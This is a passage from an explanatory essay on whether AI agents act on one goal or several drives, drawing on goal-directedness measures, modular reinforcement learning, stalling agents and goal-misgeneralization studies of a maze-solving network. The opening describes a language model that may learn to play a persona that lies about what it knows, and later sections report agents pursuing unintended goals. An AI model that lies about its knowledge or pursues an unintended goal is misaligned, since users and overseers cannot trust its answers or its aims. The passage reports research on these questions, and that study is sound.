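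In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, since Bob doesn't know about them. Researchers might find out which it learned by asking about the Olympics and an unrelated 2023 event in one question. Alice could still describe the 2023 event, but Bob couldn't.

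*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the persona account is an incomplete model of AI behaviour and will remain so. Marks and colleagues partly agree. They note that networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go aim to win without imitating anyone, and that much heavier post-training could give language models goals of that kind. But they had not noticed the account becoming a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that attributing beliefs and desires to language models predicts what they do, but holds that personas are fictional characters and that researchers should not confuse their properties with the model's. This distinction matters here only if a goal has to be more than a good predictor of behaviour.

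### Why a perfect fit proves little

On Dennett's view, it makes sense to describe a system as having goals when that is a simpler way to predict its behavior than describing its mechanism. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this view with three of his examples. We could say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but Newton's laws predict its curved path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights.

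By this standard, single-agent and committee descriptions should be judged by their predictions, and both can fit the recorded choices perfectly. Suppose researchers record the robot's choice in each of 20 situations. A single-agent description fits if its utility function gives 1 to the option the robot chose in each situation and 0 to the rest. A committee description fits if it has one drive for each option, and each drive bids 1 in situations where the robot chose that drive's option and 0 elsewhere. Both descriptions then match all 20 choices, but neither predicts what the robot will choose in a 21st situation.

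This is an identifiability problem, because no number of observations can determine which description is true. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

The problem also affects formal measures of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues note that if a utility function can depend directly on actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. They therefore restrict the utility function to chosen outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Even then, the best-fitting goal can be the wrong one. In a small grid world, they widened the target from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy for each version. The best policy went to the nearest target squares, so it scored higher for the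 narrower goal of reaching only those squares than for the actual reward.

An agent with one goal can also look as if it has two. Suppose charging overnight affects the robot's deliveries only through the battery level. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that the robot is then at least as goal-directed toward the battery level as toward the deliveries. A high goal-directedness score for the battery level is therefore no evidence of a separate drive to charge.

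### A price for complexity

Penalising complexity removes some of this freedom. In the most general version of Orseau and colleagues' method, each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability. Suppose a committee description of the robot is 40 bits longer than a single-agent one but gives each of the robot's choices a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Each choice then multiplies the odds of the committee description by 1.5, a gain of about 0.58 bits, so it becomes the more probable description after 69 choices.

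Orseau and colleagues ran experiments with a triangle that moves around a grid with four balloons. They compared describing it as an agent, which heads for a balloon, with describing it as a "device", which reacts only to its last move and the square in front. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another before reaching it. The device description made this path about a trillion times as probable as the description of an agent with one fixed goal did. The researchers then let the agent's goal change, with a prior probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, or 1/21 at step 20. Despite this penalty, the switching-agent description made the path about 700 trillion times as probable as the device description did. However, four drives that took turns according to the same probabilities would fit exactly as well as one agent whose goal changes.

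*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a different baseline. It generates policies in two ways, one more goal-directed than the other. The score is the observed policy's probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second, so a policy that is eight times as likely under the first scores 8.

Length penalties have a limited ability to distinguish agents from devices, because a general enough programming language can describe an agent as a device by including a program that interprets the agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that this adds only a fixed length to the description, so evidence can never favour the agent by more than that amount. In the same way, a single-agent description could include a program that runs a committee. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time, which increases the penalty on such imitations.

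Even a compact description may fit both views. An unrestricted utility function for 10 options in 20 situations has 200 numbers to fit. Two drives that score each option once, plus a weight for each situation, need only 40. If the 40 numbers predict as well as the 200, that is evidence of two stable sets of values. But a single agent can use the same formula:

*U*(*c*, *x*) = *w*(*c*) × *S*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*c*)) × *K*(*x*)

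where *U*(*c*, *x*) is the utility of option *x* in context *c*, *S* and *K* are its speed and caution scores, and *w*(*c*) is the weight on speed in that context. If the weight is 0.7 in an empty corridor, full speed scores 7, walking pace 6 and the detour 3. If it is 0.3 in a crowded one, the scores for full speed and the detour swap. This is one context-sensitive utility function, and it is also a weighted sum of two drives. No choice could favour one reading over the other, so researchers would have to change something inside the robot.

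### Counting goals in unseen behaviour

A description that only memorises past choices should fail to predict new ones. Researchers can test descriptions with one goal or several this way by using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) fits several reward functions, called intentions, and trains a small network to estimate which one is active at each step. It analyses the behaviour of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth and recordings of people operating a robot arm. The table gives the average log-probability of each action in data held back from fitting, where numbers closer to zero are better.

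| Intentions | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

With three intentions instead of one, the model typically gives a mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, up from 42%. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice, which correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring. But the score on unseen data keeps improving beyond three, so they didn't choose the number by that score alone. For the robot arm they show four, because with five or more the stretches of behaviour became too short to name. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the number of intentions from the data instead of fixing it beforehand.

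The scores may also overstate how well the model forecasts, because the network that picks the intention receives the current action. With one intention for each of the mice's four possible actions, it could pick the intention that matches the action and score almost perfectly without forecasting anything. A penalty on frequent switching limits this in the mouse analysis, but the robot-arm analysis had no such penalty. In preliminary experiments, a variant that predicts the intention from the previous step scored about as well, which partly eases the concern.

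Even an accurate forecast would show only that one fixed reward isn't enough to explain the behavior. A mouse that drinks and then goes home could have three drives, or it could be one agent whose utility function takes thirst as an input.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

The parts of a system may also combine into a view that most of them reject. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses such cases in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. In the standard example, three judges decide whether a defendant owes compensation. By law, compensation is due if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

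| | Contract valid? | Contract broken? | Compensation due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A vote between the three complete sets of answers ends in a tie. If the court votes only on the premises, it must award compensation, although two of the three judges think none is due. If it votes only on the conclusion, it refuses compensation, although a majority accepts each premise.

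The same could happen in a network. Suppose a robot can safely drive at full speed only if the corridor is clear and the floor is dry. One part of its network indicates that both conditions hold, a second indicates that only the corridor is clear, and a third indicates that only the floor is dry. If the robot pools the answers to each question first, it drives at full speed, although two of the three parts' outputs would have counted against it. To predict what the robot will do, researchers therefore need to know at what stage the parts' outputs combine, as well as how many parts favour each action.

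According to *Collective Wisdom*, whether a group counts as even a rudimentary agent depends on its organisation. A central bank's monetary policy committee may qualify, but a random crowd of pedestrians doesn't. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested the dilemma empirically and found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concluded that the dilemma bears on the design of institutions and doesn't show that groups have minds. Describing the court as a committee predicts its verdict if the description includes the voting procedure, so the dilemma is a stronger objection to simple head-counting than to the committee description.

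### Tests that separate the views

We already drew two tests from the veto rule: starting the robot on each option in turn, and adding a small bonus. Three more tests help distinguish the other views.

Researchers can measure how an agent responds to some combinations of two incentives and predict how it will respond to the rest. Suppose a faster route adds 2 to the log-odds that the agent moves at full speed when one person is in the corridor. A weighted sum of the drives predicts the same increase when there are five people. If the stronger drive alone determines the choice, the faster route may change the decision in one case and have no effect in the other.

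They can also add an option that the robot won't take, such as the caution drive's threatened return to the depot. In an equally weighted sum, that option scores too low to affect the choice, but in a bargain the threat can lead to a slower route.

Finally, researchers can weaken one drive and check whether the other still works as before. This is the most direct test for separate parts, although a single agent could also be built from separable parts. If every change that makes the robot slower also alters how it treats people, that supports the single-agent description. The finding that training a model on insecure code also changes its attitude to people supports it in the same way.

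In the last column of the table, context excludes both the current option and the list of alternatives. Otherwise, the single-agent view could fit any result in the first four rows.

| Test | Weighted sum | Veto for every drive | Competition or bidding | Bargaining coalition | Single context-sensitive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on each option in turn | Same final choice | Keeps the starting option | Same final choice | Start matters if it sets what drives get without a deal | Same final choice |
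| Add a small bonus for one drive | Tips near-ties | No switch while another drive objects | Matters only if it changes the winner or its favourite | May shift the terms | Tips near-ties |
| Pair two incentives in new ways | Effects add up | A gain for one drive can't offset another's loss | Only the stronger drive counts | Effects may not add up | Depends on the utility function |
| Add an option it won't take | No effect | No effect | No effect unless it changes the bids | Can change the deal | No effect |
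| Weaken one drive | The other keeps its pull | The other keeps its veto | The other may take control | The other may get better terms | Other values may change too |

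## Separately trained drives in one agent

Some reinforcement-learning agents have drives that their designers trained separately, each on its own reward. Researchers therefore know what each drive pursues and can directly study the rule that combines them. Designers usually separate drives to make learning easier. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) give the example of a bunny that must find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. Each of the three can be on any square, so there are 25³ = 15,625 possible situations. A drive that tracks only the bunny and the food, or only the bunny and the wolf, has to learn just 25² = 625.

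### Adding up the parts' values

The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. A discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, as in the multi-step auctions. The same action can have different Q-values under different policies. For example, driving to the lift is worth a lot if the robot will then get in, and nothing if it will turn back.

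*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes a design in which each part of the agent learns Q-values from its own reward and reports them for every available action. A central arbitrator adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If each part reported only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator would miss compromises such as walking pace, a good second choice for both a part rewarded for speed and a part rewarded for caution.

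The result depends on how the parts learn. After each step, a part compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus *γ* times the value of what comes next. Two standard learning methods calculate that last value differently:

- Sarsa uses the value of the action the whole agent actually takes next.
- Q-learning uses the value of the action that would be best for the part itself.

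Russell and Zimdars show that training each part of an agent on its own reward with Sarsa leads to the best behaviour for the sum of the rewards, but Q-learning doesn't. With Sarsa, the parts estimate their rewards for the same future course of action, so if one estimate is 4 and another is 5, the total for that course is 9. With Q-learning, each part's estimate assumes that it will make all the future decisions, so there may be no course of action that delivers both 4 and 5.

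Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for parts that each observe the full situation and evaluate the policy the whole agent will follow. The summed Q-values then satisfy the same equation as those of a single agent trained on the total reward. Although the agent is built from separate drives, modelling it as a single agent with one fixed utility function predicts its behaviour exactly.

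### Why the robot stalls

Suppose the delivery robot has two parcels and can deliver only one of them before its shift ends. One part gets a reward of 10 for the first parcel, and another gets 6 for the second. The robot can deliver either parcel in one step, or it can wait. Each part learns by Q-learning, so it values waiting as if its own parcel came next. With *γ* = 0.9, the values are:

| Action | First part | Second part | Sum |
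|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the first parcel | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Deliver the second parcel | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 9 | 5.4 | 14.4 |

The robot waits. A step later nothing has changed, so it waits again and never delivers either parcel. If both parts instead expected the robot to deliver the first parcel next, waiting would be worth 9 to the first part and 0 to the second. The total of 9 is less than 10, so the robot would deliver the first parcel at once.

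Laroche and colleagues give the general condition for stalling. With rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, waiting scores *γ*(*r*₁ + *r*₂), so the agent stalls if *γ* is greater than both *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂) and *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). In this example, the robot stalls at any *γ* above 0.625. At 0.6, waiting scores 9.6 and the robot delivers the first parcel.

They compare the stall with Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose. But the robot's two parcels are not equally good, and tossing a coin to break ties wouldn't help, because waiting scores higher than any other action. An agent can also stall while moving, by wandering among similar situations without ever reaching a goal.

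A stalled robot behaves much like one whose drives hold vetoes, but the bonus test for vetoes distinguishes them. If the reward for the first parcel rises above 54, delivering it scores more than waiting and the stall ends, whereas a veto would still block the delivery.

An agent can stall only if progress toward one goal can set back another. Laroche and colleagues prove that stalling can't happen if no action is worse for any part than losing a turn, as in some scheduling problems. It can happen in navigation. In one of their examples, an agent has a wall to the south and three fruits, each two moves away. Moving toward one fruit takes it further from the other two, so the move scores *γ* + 2*γ*³, while bumping into the wall scores 3*γ*². If *γ* is 0.9, these scores are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

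They tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with one part for each of 75 possible fruit positions. Eating a fruit earned 1 point and touching a ghost cost 10. When *γ* was 0.9 and each part learned as if it controlled Pac-Boy, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When *γ* was 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruits no longer counted for much. It also played almost perfectly when the parts estimated the whole's next action, even at 0.9. With noise added to the rewards, these parts did better than the ones with *γ* = 0.4, even with a noise variance 100 times larger. Each part had information only about Pac-Boy's position and its own fruit, so the proof of optimality didn't apply, but learning still succeeded.

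### Control for the drive with most to lose

An arbitrator doesn't have to add values. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, introduced a rule under which the drives compete and the one that would lose most by not being in control takes over. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with two drives and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
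| First drive | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Second drive | 0 | 0.9 |

If the drive with the highest Q-value wins, the agent takes action 1, and the drives get a total of 1.1. W-learning instead compares how much each drive would lose if the other won. The first would lose 0.1 and the second 0.9, so the second wins, the agent takes action 2, and the drives get a total of 1.9.

The drives learn these losses from experience. Whenever a drive loses, it compares the value it expected from its own action with the value it got, and moves its bid toward the difference. The winner's bid stays the same. If the winner also updated, its bid would fall toward zero, because it loses nothing while in control, and the contest would never settle. The winner doesn't pay its bid, unlike in auctions with internal money.

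W-learning can only choose an action that at least one drive ranks first. The speed and caution drives would each lose 10 if the other took control, so they tie, and the robot either goes at full speed or takes the detour. Each drive would lose only 4 at walking pace, but W-learning can't choose it because neither ranks it first.

Addition has a different weakness. Humphrys expected it to keep most drives satisfied at the expense of a few, even when one of those few faced a loss it could never recover. Suppose ten drives would each lose 1 if the robot left its post, and an eleventh would lose 9 if it stayed. Under addition, the robot stays because leaving would bring a total loss of 10, whereas under W-learning it leaves.

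Humphrys compared several rules in a simulated house robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers and recharge:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner trained on the overall reward | 6.3 |
| Hand-written order of priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning | 13.4 |
| Learned switch between drives | 13.6 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.3 |
| W-learning with negotiation | 18.2 |

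In the negotiated version, a randomly chosen drive starts as leader. Every other drive calculates what it would lose if the leader's action went ahead, and the one with the largest loss takes the lead if that loss exceeds the leader's own bid. This repeats until no drive can take over, which took 2.3 rounds on average.

For the three methods in which drives competed directly, Humphrys set the sizes of the drives' rewards with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies the best candidates. It selected the combinations with the best overall score, so the common goal influenced how strong each drive was, and these scores don't show that selfish drives serve that goal by themselves. Humphrys didn't test addition, and the single learner used neural networks with only ten hidden units each, so its low score is little evidence about larger networks. In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*,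 a chapter of his thesis, Humphrys still expected his approach to beat the alternatives, but acknowledged that W-learning might not be its best version. Drives that don't share the same actions can discover what they lose under another drive's control only by experiencing it, which is impractical for every pair of drives.

### Arrow's theorem

Humphrys's search shows how much the choice between drives can depend on the size of their rewards. Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to combine drives written by different people without first matching their scales. They recount a result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), who applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to an arbitrator that combines drives. If there are at least three possible actions, no arbitrator can meet all of these conditions:

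- It works for any set of drives.
- If every drive prefers an action, it selects that action.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one drive's values by a constant doesn't affect its choice.
- No drive always gets its way.

Majority voting shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose a robot has speed, caution and battery drives, which rank three routes:

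| Drive | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Corridor | Courtyard | Basement |
| Caution | Courtyard | Basement | Corridor |
| Battery | Basement | Corridor | Courtyard |

Two of the three drives prefer the corridor to the courtyard, two prefer the courtyard to the basement, and two prefer the basement to the corridor. The agent's overall preferences are circular, like the stamp collector's, although each drive's ranking is coherent.

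Adding Q-values avoids circles but violates the fourth condition. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the rewards of the bunny's wolf-avoiding part by ten, the agent that added Q-values settled at a lower score. The weights stayed equal while the units changed, as with the rescaled speed scores earlier.

Rescaling each drive's values to run from 0 to 1 would satisfy the fourth condition but violate the third. In the original corridor example, the rescaled totals are 1 for full speed, 1.2 for walking pace and 1 for the detour. Adding a flooded stairwell, worth −50 to the speed drive and 5 to the caution drive, stretches the speed drive's scale and brings its other three values close together, at 1, 0.93 and 0.83. The totals become 1, 1.53 and 1.83, so the robot switches from walking pace to the detour, even though it would never take the stairwell, which scores only 0.5. A network that normalises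 its drives in this way could therefore appear to be bargaining in the test that adds an option the agent won't take.

Simpkins and Isbell relax the last condition instead. Their arbitrator uses its own reward to learn which part should decide in each situation. Increasing the wolf-avoiding part's rewards no longer harms performance, because the arbitrator doesn't use the parts' Q-values. However, they judged the agent by the same reward that trained the arbitrator, so good performance was less surprising than it would have been for drives that never received that reward. Because the arbitrator chooses which part decides, its reward is the best guide to the agent's overall goal.

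The theorem matters less for a network trained as a whole. Programmers need the fourth condition because they want to reuse parts, but joint training can adjust the parts' scales to one another. The third condition prevents a drive from gaining by misreporting its preferences, which matters only if drives can misreport them. Arrow's theorem requires a complete ranking, so a veto rule avoids the problem by leaving some pairs of options unranked.

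### Agents with several needs

The most direct evidence that separate drives can help comes from agents that must keep several internal levels steady, as an animal must eat and drink. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) placed agents on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent had an internal level for each resource, with a target of 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so an agent that stayed at one resource would run short of the others.

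One agent had a single network, which received a combined reward for moving the levels closer to their targets. The other had four networks, one for each need, and chose the action with the highest sum of Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and every network received the same information. Each agent had 30,000 steps to learn while its levels ran down.

The single network did better when it began with a long period of random actions, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent needed almost no random exploration to do at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the drives takes the place of random exploration. When the agent goes somewhere because it needs water, the other three networks also learn about places they would not have sent it.

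In another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through training. The single network's control of the other three levels got worse and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

Part of this advantage may come from how the experiment combined the four distances from target into the single network's reward, which was the reduction in the square root of the sum of their fourth powers. If one level moves from 2 units away from its target to 1 while the others are on target, both agents earn a total reward of 3. But if the fourth level is stuck 15 units from its target, the same improvement earns the single network only about 0.03, while the modular agent still earns 3. Researchers could train a single network on the plain sum of the four separate rewards to separate the effect of modularity from that of the reward formula.

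The modular agent's networks used Q-learning, which can lead to stalling. Dulberg and colleagues set *γ* to 0.5 because it worked best for the single network. With *γ* that low, expected future rewards added little to each part's values, which probably limited stalling.

A larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various environments. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew. The study attributes these advantages to exploration and more efficient representations within each part.

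*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the subagents in the 2023 study as competing when the agent selects an action. Competing drives could still produce a compromise, at least in the 2022 agents, which added together each action's values for the different needs. The chosen action might not rank first for any single need.

### Drives that nobody designed

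All these agents have parts with their own rewards, unlike most networks. This difference matters for stalling. When the robot waits, the first part predicts 9, receives no reward, and calculates that its parcel is still worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Its prediction matches its own calculation, so it has no error to learn from. The same is true of the second part, and neither part's update uses the total of 14.4.

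A network that learned one Q-value for the total reward would correct this mistake. If its estimate for waiting started at 14.4, the next target would be 0.9 × 14.4 = 12.96, and the estimate would keep falling until it reached 9, by which point delivering the first parcel would score higher. Training on a shared reward therefore discourages stalls as well as inconsistent trade-offs, but only in situations that come up during training.

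Researchers can also try to infer separate drives from behaviour. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses modular reinforcement learning to model people, partly because the calculations for a single learner grow exponentially with the number of relevant features. As with the mice in the labyrinth, a good fit alone wouldn't show that a person contains separate parts.

Researchers could look inside a network for a signal that tracks its prediction of one kind of reward, then strengthen a competing drive until that drive was sure to control the next few actions. If the signal falls, it reflects the other drive's control, as Sarsa's value estimates do. If it stays high even though the reward is no longer coming, adding it to the other drives' signals could make the network stall.

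## A maze-solving network with two goals

When a network is trained as a whole on a single reward, nobody knows in advance which drives it has, so researchers have to look for them in its behaviour and internal signals. They have done this in some detail for a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese.

### Moving the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simple video games and then moved the object that earned the reward. In one game, a mouse was trained to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it used that skill for the wrong goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

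If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner earn the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues therefore also trained agents with the cheese at random places in a larger region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions more often found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another game, CoinRun, the agent runs to the right and collects a coin that is normally at the far end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

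They also found that two parts of one agent can learn different targets. Their CoinRun agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The high value the critic gave to the wall was therefore not a drive of the finished agent, since it had no influence on what the agent did.

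In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the inside of one of the maze networks. They believed they were the first to pinpoint representations of a goal inside a trained policy network. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives an image of the whole maze at every step. During training, the cheese could be on any free square in the 5-by-5 region at the top right, so the mouse had to find the cheese, not just go to the corner, to earn the reward. Even so, when the cheese is outside that region, the trained mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

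### The choice at the fork

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and then split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and excluded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239.

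The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing that it will do so is right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues then used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy in mazes held back from the fitting. The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of them is longer:

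| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse's odds of choosing each goal therefore depend on the maze. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the network outputs probabilities and the mouse's moves are partly random.

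The most surprising of the three is the straight-line distance to the cheese. The mouse has to walk, and the image shows every wall, so an ideal planner would count only steps. But if two pieces of cheese are the same number of steps away, the mouse seems to prefer the one that is closer in a straight line. Turner, who supervised the study, proposed testing for this effect before the project began. He reasoned from shard theory that nearby cheese would more strongly activate whatever pulls the mouse toward it.

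The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two effects. Leaving this distance out of the regression lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and it tends to be long in mazes where the walk is also long, so the two are hard to separate. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes. More steps to the cheese made the mouse less likely to reach it in all 13. A longer straight line did so in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one. According to the discussion under the team's earlier post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the effect was also absent from some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs.

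### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like a coarse map of the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, they found that the high values in 11 of these channels moved with it.

To test whether the mouse's choices depend on these channels, the researchers replaced the values in all 11 with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should not change the mouse's choices when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, replacing the values changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was not. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information.

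The contrast is smaller when averaged over every square in a maze. Values from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88% on average, and values from random mazes changed them by 1.26%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. An average can hide a large effect at a few forks, but the researchers acknowledged that the result was somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

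The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of the network. Setting a single number in channel 55 to 5.5 often made the mouse walk to the matching place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

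Another method changes all the numbers at that stage at once. Mini and colleagues recorded them with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar corner vector by comparing a maze with one where the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. In the maze they show, adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, without either interfering with the other.

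### Where the cheese is and how much it matters

A reader of the earlier post asked why the researchers treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The channel could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that the bread is in the other cupboard will walk there without becoming any hungrier.

Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position. On this definition, changing the apparent position of the cheese does change the motivation. Grietzer added that channels such as 42 and 88 also encode the cheese's position, but seem to make the mouse more likely to go there under slightly different conditions. In one maze, for example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain areas.

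Most of the results still favour the reader's interpretation of the channels themselves. When Mini and colleagues inserted values from a maze with the cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that position. If the cheese in that maze was far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored its position, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit changed where the cheese seemed to be, but whether the mouse pursued it still depended on some later computation. Subtracting the cheese vector also often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since a stronger signal makes little difference to a mouse that already detects the cheese.

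In later experiments, in mazes without walls, the same network registered distant cheese without acting on it. Simple classifiers could identify from its signals whether there was any cheese, almost perfectly at most stages, wherever the mouse and the cheese were. But the cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was near it. The mouse may behave differently in ordinary mazes, because mazes without walls are unlike anything in training.

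Researchers can make a similar mistake when they infer a preference from behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, as if it cared more about colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image and that the choice of channel was arbitrary, so the apparent preference for yellow came from how the agents recognised their target.

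### Two drives or one agent

The simplest single-agent description is that the mouse values both the cheese and the corner, and values each less the further it has to walk. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 6, and each step reduces these values by a tenth. At a fork five steps from the corner, the corner is worth 6 × 0.9⁵, or about 3.5. If the cheese is eight steps away, it is worth 4.3, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 12 steps away, it is worth 2.8, so the mouse goes to the corner.

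This agent doesn't explain why cheese near the corner is more attractive. In one maze from the earlier post, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner. If only walking distance mattered, the cheese closer to the mouse should attract it more, and the corner should attract it less because it is further away. Two drives activated by context explain this more easily. The mouse earned all its rewards near the top right, so cheese there is more like the cheese it was rewarded for in training and activates the cheese drive more strongly.

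| Finding | Two drives activated by context | One agent that values cheese less with distance |
|---|---|---|
| A longer walk makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese | Fits if distance weakens the cheese drive | Fits directly |
| The straight-line distance matters when the number of steps is the same | Turner expected this | Fits if the agent misjudges how far it has to walk |
| Cheese near the corner is more attractive | Fits, because training rewarded cheese there | Fits only if the value of cheese also depends on where it is |
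| Researchers can weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen that of the corner together | Fits directly | Fits if the agent evaluates the two targets separately |

The effect of straight-line distance doesn't rule out a single agent. A network of this type passes information between neighbouring squares one layer at a time, so it may not measure long routes exactly and may use straight-line distance as a rough substitute. A single agent with poor estimates of distance would behave like one whose cheese drive responds to cheese that looks close. Researchers could test this by checking how accurately the network's signals encode the number of steps along a route. If the encoding is accurate and straight-line distance still affects the choice, poor estimates can't be the reason.

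With enough inputs, a single utility function can fit every row of the table. But the two-drive description led Turner to look for the straight-line effect in advance, whereas the effect has to be added to the single-agent description afterwards. That counts in favour of two drives, though only to the extent that the effect is real. "Reach the cheese" is in any case a poor description of the whole network's goal, because the three distances predict the mouse's behaviour much better.

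Both descriptions are also too simple. According to the earlier post, the mouse's goals are not just some combination of getting the cheese and going to the top right. In some mazes it goes to neither, and in the middle of a maze without walls or cheese it shows no clear preference for any direction.

We can learn little about how the network combines its two drives from the mouse's choice at a fork, because the mouse only picks a route and can't vary something graded, such as its walking pace. It takes the same route whether the network adds the opposing pulls or follows only the stronger one. Logistic regression assumes that the effects of the three distances add up, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network adds them.

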